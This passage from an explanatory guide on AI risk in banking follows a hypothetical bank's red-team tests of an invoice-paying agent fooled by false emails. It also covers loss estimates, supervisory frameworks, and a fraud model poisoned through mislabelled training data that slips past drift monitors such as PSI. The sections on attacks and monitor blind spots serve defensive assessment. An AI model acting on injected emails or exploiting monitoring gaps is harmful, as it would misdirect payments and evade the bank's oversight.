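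Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem for the test, as they were for the PIGuard filter. If a bank reuses the same 300 emails in next year's test, it will probably overestimate its agent's security, because its engineers will have spent a year fixing the weaknesses those emails revealed.

At Larkfield, the testers practise for two days and find that the agent is more likely to accept an email that quotes the number of a recent invoice. A criminal could get one by breaking into a supplier's mailbox. With this wording, 12 of 300 emails (4%) succeed on fresh records. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%, entirely above the 1% limit that the first test suggested.

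| What to record | Larkfield's result |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent accept an account that the testers control |
| Attacker's access | Can email the agent; knows a customer, its supplier and a recent invoice number |
| Attempts | 300 emails about 300 suppliers, after two days of practice |
| Success rate | 12 of 300, or 4% |
| Uncertainty | 2% to 7% at 95% confidence |
| Exact version | The model, instructions, tools and payment limits in use on the test date |

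A test result applies only to the version tested. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks traditional validation at a single point in time may not be enough when a system's outputs vary or when updates, prompts or suppliers change its behaviour.

### From a success rate to a yearly loss

The assessor estimates what the manager's version would lose in an average year:

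yearly loss = false emails a year × success rate × money paid per success × share not recovered

Her middle estimate is 200 × 4% × £2,500 × 70% = £14,000. Only the success rate comes from a test. The last column of the table shows how the £14,000 changes when she varies only one assumption.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False emails a year | 50 | 200 | 2,000 | Staff noticed 50 last year; the rest is a guess | £3,500 to £140,000 |
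| Success rate | 2% | 4% | 7% | Red-team test | £7,000 to £24,500 |
| Money paid per success | £1,500 | £2,500 | £5,000 | Guess at what the agent pays before the supplier complains | £8,400 to £28,000 |
| Share not recovered | 50% | 70% | 90% | Guess based on other payment frauds | £10,000 to £18,000 |

The bank would lose £750 a year if all four low figures were right, and £630,000 if all four high figures were. Both extremes are unlikely, but reporting only £14,000 would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

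The number of false emails matters most, and red-teaming cannot measure it. Ten times as many test attempts with the same 4% success rate would narrow the estimated loss to between about £12,000 and £17,000, if the other assumptions were right. The assessor would learn more by spending a few days searching the agent's mailbox for false emails that staff missed.

The 4% success rate is probably too high for most criminals, since many won't have a recent invoice number. But those who succeed will send more emails, so the number of attempts may rise with the success rate. A simple multiplication misses this, as well as the possibility of a very large loss in a single day. A gang with an email that works reliably could redirect payments meant for many suppliers at once and take up to £300,000, the agent's daily cap. A one in 20 chance of this in a given year would add £15,000 to the average yearly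 loss, more than doubling the middle estimate.

Before a bank subtracts an insurance payout from its estimated loss, it should check that the policy covers that loss. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, reports that standard wording now lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

The estimate also includes only the bank's losses. A supplier may have to wait weeks for a payment that went to a criminal. If the loan assistant leaked applicants' private papers, a yearly loss in pounds would leave out much of the harm.

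### Release, restrict, simplify or decline

Larkfield has four choices. It could release the manager's version, or it could keep the phone calls and restrict the agent to accounts that staff have confirmed. It could also replace the agent with a script that pays an invoice only if the account, order number and amount all match the bank's records, and leave the rest to clerks, or it could choose not to automate the work.

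To compare them, the assessor makes more assumptions. The agent costs £20,000 a year to run and the script £2,000. Staff cost £30 an hour and work 250 days a year, so the phone calls cost £12,500 a year. The calls stop nine out of ten of the false accounts that would otherwise get through. The script handles 280 of the 400 daily invoices, and a clerk needs three minutes for each of the others. Without the phone calls, false emails would fool clerks as often as they fool the agent.

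| Yearly cost, including average losses | 50 false emails | 200 false emails | 2,000 false emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: the agent checks accounts | £23,500 | £34,000 | £160,000 |
| Restrict: staff phone suppliers | £32,850 | £33,900 | £46,500 |
| Simpler rules: script and clerks | £59,850 | £60,900 | £73,500 |
| Decline: clerks pay every invoice | £162,850 | £163,900 | £176,500 |

The manager is right that the phone calls cost more than they save at 50 false emails a year. The two versions of the agent cost almost exactly the same at 200 emails, and above that the calls are worth making. The table doesn't include the £300,000 day, which also counts in favour of the calls.

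The assessor searches the mailbox and finds 260 false emails from the past year, so she keeps the phone calls. The manager can still reduce the cost of the calls, for example by finding out why so many suppliers have new accounts.

The script would be the better choice if it could handle nearly all the invoices. Declining to deploy an AI system makes sense when a single successful attack would be intolerable and ordinary software can't limit the damage. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can open every customer's file might be such a case. At the other extreme, a bank could do much lighter testing before releasing a tool that drafts internal memos.

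### What US supervisors look for

US agencies issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 advice on credit-scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank for not following it. A US bank with Larkfield's three systems could use the guidance for the card-fraud model but not for the loan assistant or the payments agent, which are outside its scope.

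The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework for examiners published in November, deals mainly with those two kinds of system. It has sixteen components in six pillars. The last column of this table gives examples of what a bank with Larkfield's agent might show an examiner.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | A written limit that testers can try to break |
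| Risk | What happens if it acts wrongly | Estimates of the yearly loss and the worst day |
| Control | What prevents harmful actions | The payee list, phone calls and daily cap |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named manager and the reviewers' results on planted payments |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and recovers from failures | The record of a practice shutdown |
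| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Red-team results for the current version |

The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown notes that its language is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC took the same approach to conventional security in 2023, when it gave examiners a work programme that set no new expectations (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC publishes cybersecurity supervision work program*, 2023).

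According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), departing from the framework does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to address. But a bank may break existing laws if its AI gives customers false information or mishandles money-laundering alerts. Crowell & Moring add that banks may have to prove that their human oversight works, using records of what reviewers approved and when they intervened. Steptoe suggests that banks also have test results, limits on autonomous actions, override procedures and incident records ready for examiners.

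Steptoe reports that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents US state regulators, issued its own AI framework for examiners in September 2026. The federal agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk the same month and later extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Jones Walker's *Compliance Update* (2026).

### Voluntary frameworks and rules elsewhere

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026, is a longer and more detailed list. Its 230 control objectives adapt NIST's general advice on AI to financial firms. It can help an assessor find controls she has forgotten, but the number of controls in place is a poor measure of security. A bank that met 229 of the objectives could still be at serious risk if it failed to limit what its agent could spend. The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound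 practices are broader and, like the framework, voluntary.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025, and it requires certain important firms to undergo penetration tests based on realistic threats at least every three years. Those tests cover an AI system only if the testers include it and attack its inputs. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems will have to resist poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply.

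The Act's high-risk category doesn't match a ranking by possible loss. The category could include a system that helps decide on individuals' loans, but the Act exempts fraud-detection systems from the creditworthiness category and doesn't list agents that pay invoices. An EU bank that planned its testing around the Act alone would put the most effort into the system that Larkfield's assessor ranked lowest.

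In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, and cover how these banks identify, govern, develop and independently validate models, and how they reduce model risk. Unlike the US guidance, they don't exclude generative AI. The Bank of England also runs CBEST, a programme of realistic penetration tests for important financial firms.

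The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. None of these authorities specifies an acceptable attack success rate, so a bank has to choose and justify its own.

### Is flexible guidance enough?

The ABA Banking Journal reported in May 2026 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, saw AI's rapid evolution as a reason for adaptable guidance. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly. Fixed rules could become outdated. If regulators had required agents in 2024 to resist *AgentDojo*'s standard attack, they would now be approving agents that fail against attackers who adapt.

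The opinion piece in American Banker accepts part of this argument. It says that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models was slowing careful adoption, and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit. But it objects that the agencies did not replace the framework. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents, but banks won't know in advance what answer would satisfy them.

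The piece concerns the April guidance. The OCC's November framework has since filled some of the gap by describing what examiners may consider. But it is for examiners of OCC-supervised banks, and a bank could follow it while testing its agent with only 20 old attacks. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee made a similar complaint, criticising the UK authorities for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance and calling for stress tests that involve AI.

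Critics also worry about what examiners can do when they find a weakness. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule setting standards for formal findings. The FDIC has since narrowed its consumer-protection examinations as well. From January 2027, the threshold for a high-severity violation will rise from $10,000 to $50,000 in total compensation owed to customers, according to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026). A chatbot error that cost 4,000 customers $10 each, or $40,000 in total, would exceed the old threshold but not the new one.

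In an October letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the heads of the banking agencies to reverse policies that curb examiners' enforcement powers. She said the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports. Supporters can reply that examiners will spend less time on paperwork and more on serious problems. The rules are only months old, so it is too early to judge from the results which side is right.

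Regulators could close part of the gap by requiring banks to record, for every high-risk system, the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the success rate and the system version, while leaving the choice of attacks to the testers. Examiners could then compare banks and question a clean result from only 20 attempts. Meeting this requirement would cost little for an agent that reads emails, but more for face recognition, where testers have to make masks.

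In late November 2026, the FDIC asked for comments on its technology examinations, including how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation" and how they should assess banks' responses to AI threats. Comments are due around mid-January 2027. The FDIC is considering changes, but the request doesn't yet contain new instructions for banks.

Larkfield's manager could propose his own controlled experiment. For three months, the agent would decide which new accounts to accept, but staff would still phone every supplier before any money moved. The bank could then count the false accounts that the agent would have accepted. At the current rate, it would receive about 65 false emails in that time. If each had a 4% chance of success, there would still be a 7% chance that all of them failed.

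## Monitoring live systems and recovering from failure

Suppose Larkfield trains a new version of its card-fraud model on the file that lists 200 of the fraud ring's payments as genuine, and starts using that version on 1 March. The new version approves payments of £25 to £30 from new devices at newly opened online shops, and the ring makes 300 such payments a day.

Nothing looks wrong at Larkfield, where the servers are running, every payment gets a valid score in time, and the logs contain no errors. Its ordinary alarms go off for crashes, slow responses and malformed data, none of which have occurred.

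### Waiting for the outcomes

A bank learns that it has approved a fraud only when a customer reports it or an investigator confirms it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured this delay in a real card-fraud system. The system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

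A large failure would soon be obvious if Larkfield's missed frauds came to light at that speed. If the model suddenly missed 400 frauds a day instead of 100, confirmed frauds would rise from 100 to 190 on the first day, with 120 from that day and 70 from earlier days. But if the model missed 130, the first day's count would rise only to 109, which could easily be chance.

Lenders wait much longer to learn whether their decisions were right. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) used records of 196,587 credit-card customers and counted those who defaulted within nine months of opening an account. A lender using this nine-month window could not finish judging its June decisions until the following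 March.

Some outcomes never arrive, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an error rate based on late outcomes is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision or the outcome, but is otherwise biased. Larkfield's error rate is biased because customers are less likely to notice small frauds.

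### Drift during the pandemic

Drift can also make a model less accurate, even when no one attacks it. In *data drift*, the inputs change, for example when more customers shop online. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. A missed mortgage payment was a warning sign before 2020, but during the pandemic many lenders let customers postpone payments, so a gap in payments became a weaker sign of default.

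For *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of the banks reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The survey didn't measure how much worse. Traditional models also needed recalibration. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concluded that banks needed to monitor their models more continuously than one-off validation allows.

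Monitoring the inputs can reveal data drift before outcomes arrive, but not concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) added artificial drift to a public set of about 590,000 transactions. Its monitoring, which used no outcomes, detected drift every time the inputs changed but never when only their link to fraud changed.

Input alarms can also go off when the model is working well. Using the same public data, Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, found that 54% to 70% of the inputs had changed significantly in each of four later periods. A random forest trained on known frauds showed no significant loss of performance. An anomaly detector trained without fraud labels got worse, and retraining helped but did not stop the decline. Part of that decline may reflect lower fraud rates in the later periods,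 which make correct alerts rarer.

### The population stability index

Banks often look for drift with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide scores or inputs into bands, called bins, and compare the share of cases in each bin with the share when they built the model:

PSI = sum over bins of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Suppose Larkfield's model originally put 70% of payments in the low-risk bin, 20% in the middle and 10% in the high-risk bin. The shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%.

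| Bin | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = 0.015 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 × ln(0.25 / 0.20) = 0.011 |
| High risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 × ln(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.020 |

The total is about 0.047. By convention, teams take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model when it is above 0.25. Larkfield would therefore do nothing, even though 50,000 more payments a day now fall in the high-risk bin.

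*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) attributes these limits to a 1994 book by Lewis. The limits don't account for the number of cases. In simulations with 50 borrowers in ten equal bins, the PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time when nothing had changed. With a million borrowers, a substantial shift can stay below the limits. Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026) reports that credit teams still treat 0.1 as a warning line.

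The fraud ring's 300 payments hardly change the PSI. Even if all of them moved from the high-risk bin to the low-risk one, the low-risk share would rise only from 70% to 70.03%, and the high-risk share would fall only from 10% to 9.97%. The PSI would be about 0.000001.

Lowering the limit wouldn't help much. Potgieter and colleagues note that the number of cases multiplied by the PSI follows a chi-square distribution when the population hasn't changed. For a million payments in three bins, chance would push the PSI above 0.000006 only 5% of the time. The ring's payments don't raise the PSI even that far. But if ordinary weekend shopping moved 0.2% of payments from the high-risk bin to the low-risk one, the PSI would be about 0.00005, enough to set off the alarm every Saturday at that limit.

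### Other ways to watch a model

*Canary cases* are test inputs with known answers that staff regularly send through the live system. Larkfield could replay 200 old frauds each morning, without moving any money, and check that the model still blocks about 180. This would quickly reveal tampering, such as an intruder setting the decision threshold to 1. Staff can also use a fake loan application with a known income to test the loan assistant, whose supplier might change the model overnight. Canaries can't reveal evasion, because the model still gives its usual answers to old frauds.

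In *random manual review*, staff phone customers about approved payments that nobody has disputed. About 400 of the 994,000 payments approved each day are fraudulent, including the ring's, so 50 random calls a day would find one fraud about every 50 days. If staff instead chose the 50 calls from the 3,000 daily payments at newly opened online shops, they would find about five frauds a day. But they need to keep some calls random, or they will find fraud only where they already suspect it.

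A *query-pattern alert* flags signs that someone is practising an attack, as the thief did when he used six stolen cards to search for a payment limit. It can warn the bank before the main losses start, but it will probably miss a thief who spreads his attempts over several weeks or practises on a copy of the model.

Larkfield can also count *losses by segment*, such as type of shop. Suppose it normally confirms 100 missed frauds a day, an average of four in each of 25 segments. Few customers notice the ring's small payments, but eight a day dispute one. The total rises to 108, which looks ordinary, while the count for newly opened online shops rises from four to 12. If frauds are independent, some segment will reach 12 by chance only about once every six weeks.

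| Check | Result for the ring's 300 payments a day | Best at catching |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | About 0.000001 | Large changes in customers or data |
| Canary cases | Normal, since no canary resembles the payments | Changes to the model or threshold |
| 50 completely random calls | One fraud about every 50 days | Frauds that nobody disputes |
| Query-pattern alert | Probably nothing, since the ring already knows what works | Trial and error |
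| Losses by segment | 12 confirmed frauds a day instead of four | Attacks on one kind of payment |

### Would a performance dashboard reveal an attack?

An attack may not show up on the dashboard managers use to follow the model's performance. Larkfield's dashboard shows response times, the approval rate, average scores and the PSI. The ring raises the approval rate by 0.03 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

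Some dashboards also estimate the error rate from the model's own scores. If 100 payments each score 0.3, the software estimates that 30 are fraudulent. Solozobov points out that this works only while the scores match the true chances of fraud. The ring's 300 payments score 0.3 each, so the software estimates 90 frauds when all 300 are fraudulent. An attacker who lowers his payments' scores also lowers the estimated error rate.

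Zeng and colleagues list the robustness of monitoring signals as an open problem. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that attackers can also manipulate drift detection, because most methods assume that changes in the data are unrelated to the deployed model.

Dashboards are still useful for detecting broad, obvious failures, such as a supplier's update that raises every device's risk score. They can also help detect attacks if they show confirmed losses by segment. The assessor can test Larkfield's dashboard by adding 300 simulated frauds to a recording of last month's payments and asking the monitoring team to find them.

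### Telling drift, attack and error apart

When the count for new online shops reaches 12, the assessor has to find out why. She runs the confirmed frauds through the February and March versions of the model. February's version scores them at 0.9 and March's scores them at 0.3, so the problem came in with the new version. If both had scored them at 0.3, she would have suspected a change in how thieves or customers were behaving.

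She then searches the training file and finds 200 nearly identical payments at five shops that all opened in the same week, which suggests an attack. The table lists other evidence she could use.

| Evidence | Ordinary error | Drift | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Close to the rate in tests | Moves away from it, often across many segments | May look normal overall but high in one segment |
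| Links between cases | Few | A shared outside cause, such as a recession | Shared shops, devices or accounts |
| After a threshold change | Errors change roughly as tests predicted | The trend continues | Payments may move to just below the new threshold |

None of these signs is conclusive. Thousands of unconnected thieves copying a trick from the same website would look much like drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) notes that nobody can know in advance whether a change in the data is genuine or caused by an attacker. The bank should limit its losses before it finds out which it is.

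### Stopping the system and falling back

Larkfield first has to stop the model or limit what it can decide. If it switched the model off and approved everything, it would lose about £80,000 a day. Instead, it can decline payments from new devices at newly opened online shops until customers confirm them in the bank's app. If there are 1,000 such payments a day, this stops the ring's 300 and inconveniences about 700 honest customers.

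Someone must have the authority to intervene at night if a system fails. US examiners have been asking banks whether they have kill switches and who may step in during a failure, according to Quartz (2026).

Next, rules or staff take over the work the model no longer does. Nguyen and colleagues say a real-time card check must finish within about 100 milliseconds, so staff can't do all of the work of Larkfield's model. Written rules can, but staff may have to review the payments the rules flag. If the rules flagged 2% of payments, staff would have 20,000 a day to review. At two minutes each, that would take about 83 people working eight-hour days. A team of ten could review only 2,400, so Larkfield would have to loosen the rules and accept more fraud.

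Going back to older rules can also bring back their false alarms. Bholat and colleagues report that one large UK bank used machine learning to cut false alarms in its money-laundering checks by 70%. If its staff now handled 300 false alarms a day, the old rules would give them about 1,000.

The payments agent is easier to replace. Paying its 400 daily invoices by hand would take 20 hours at three minutes each, so the three people in the accounts team could do it if they dropped most of their other work. At the end of the month, 600 invoices would take 30 hours, and Larkfield would need a fourth person. The bank should practise paying invoices by hand for a day, because staff may have forgotten how to do it or lost their access to the payment system.

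### Keeping the evidence and finding the affected decisions

Before anyone repairs the model, engineers copy its parameters, threshold and training file, and the inputs and outputs of its decisions. For an agent, they also need the full prompts, the documents it read and a record of every tool it used, because running a language model again may not reproduce its answer, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version that produced the error. National Law Review advises banks to check in advance that they can preserve prompts and activity logs, suspend agents and reverse their actions.

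The assessor then looks for the affected decisions. The March version ran for 15 days and scored 15 million payments. She runs them all through the February version, which would have blocked 12,000 payments that the March version approved and approved 8,000 that it blocked. The March version may be right about some of these, and the comparison can't find payments that both versions got wrong. She starts with the ring's 4,500 payments, worth about £124,000.

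Larkfield deals with the payments first, because thieves may soon move the money out of reach. It asks the shops' banks to return what they can and refunds the customers, including those who never noticed. Then it turns to the 8,000 blocked payments. Loan officers see these blocks and may have refused loans to some of the customers because of them. The bank should reconsider those applications without waiting for complaints. A customer who borrowed £10,000 elsewhere at 12% instead of 7% pays about £500 more in interest a year.

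### Repairing the model

The quickest repair is to restore February's version (*rollback*). It works here because February's version still blocks the ring's payments. If the ring had been adding frauds to the training data since the autumn, February's version might have learned the same mistake. Rollback also fails against evasion when the old version has the same gap as the new one. The assessor should therefore repeat the attack on the old version before restoring it. Even a clean old version may miss newer kinds of fraud.

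Retraining on the same file would repeat the mistake. In the simple model used earlier to explain poisoning, correcting all 200 of the ring's labels raises the score from 90/300, or 0.3, to 290/300, or 0.97. But if investigators find and correct only 100 of them, the score is 190/300, or 0.63, and the payments still go through. They have to correct at least 151 to raise the score above the threshold of 0.8.

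Automatic retraining can make matters worse. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) warns that models retrained on their own predictions may be open to poisoning. In its simulation of late labels for Android malware, models with drift detectors caught less malware than those without, because the labels available for retraining were out of date by the time a detector raised an alarm. Banks also get fraud labels late, though results for malware may not hold for card fraud.

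Larkfield's engineers correct the labels they can find, retrain the model and test it against new variations of the ring's payments. They then run it in *shadow mode*, where it scores live payments but February's version makes the decisions. They run it this way for at least ten days so that most frauds have time to be discovered. The extra check on new online shops stays in place until this trial ends. The assessor also adds 20 of the ring's payments to the canary cases, with the amounts and shops changed, because the ring is unlikely to reuse exactly the same ones.
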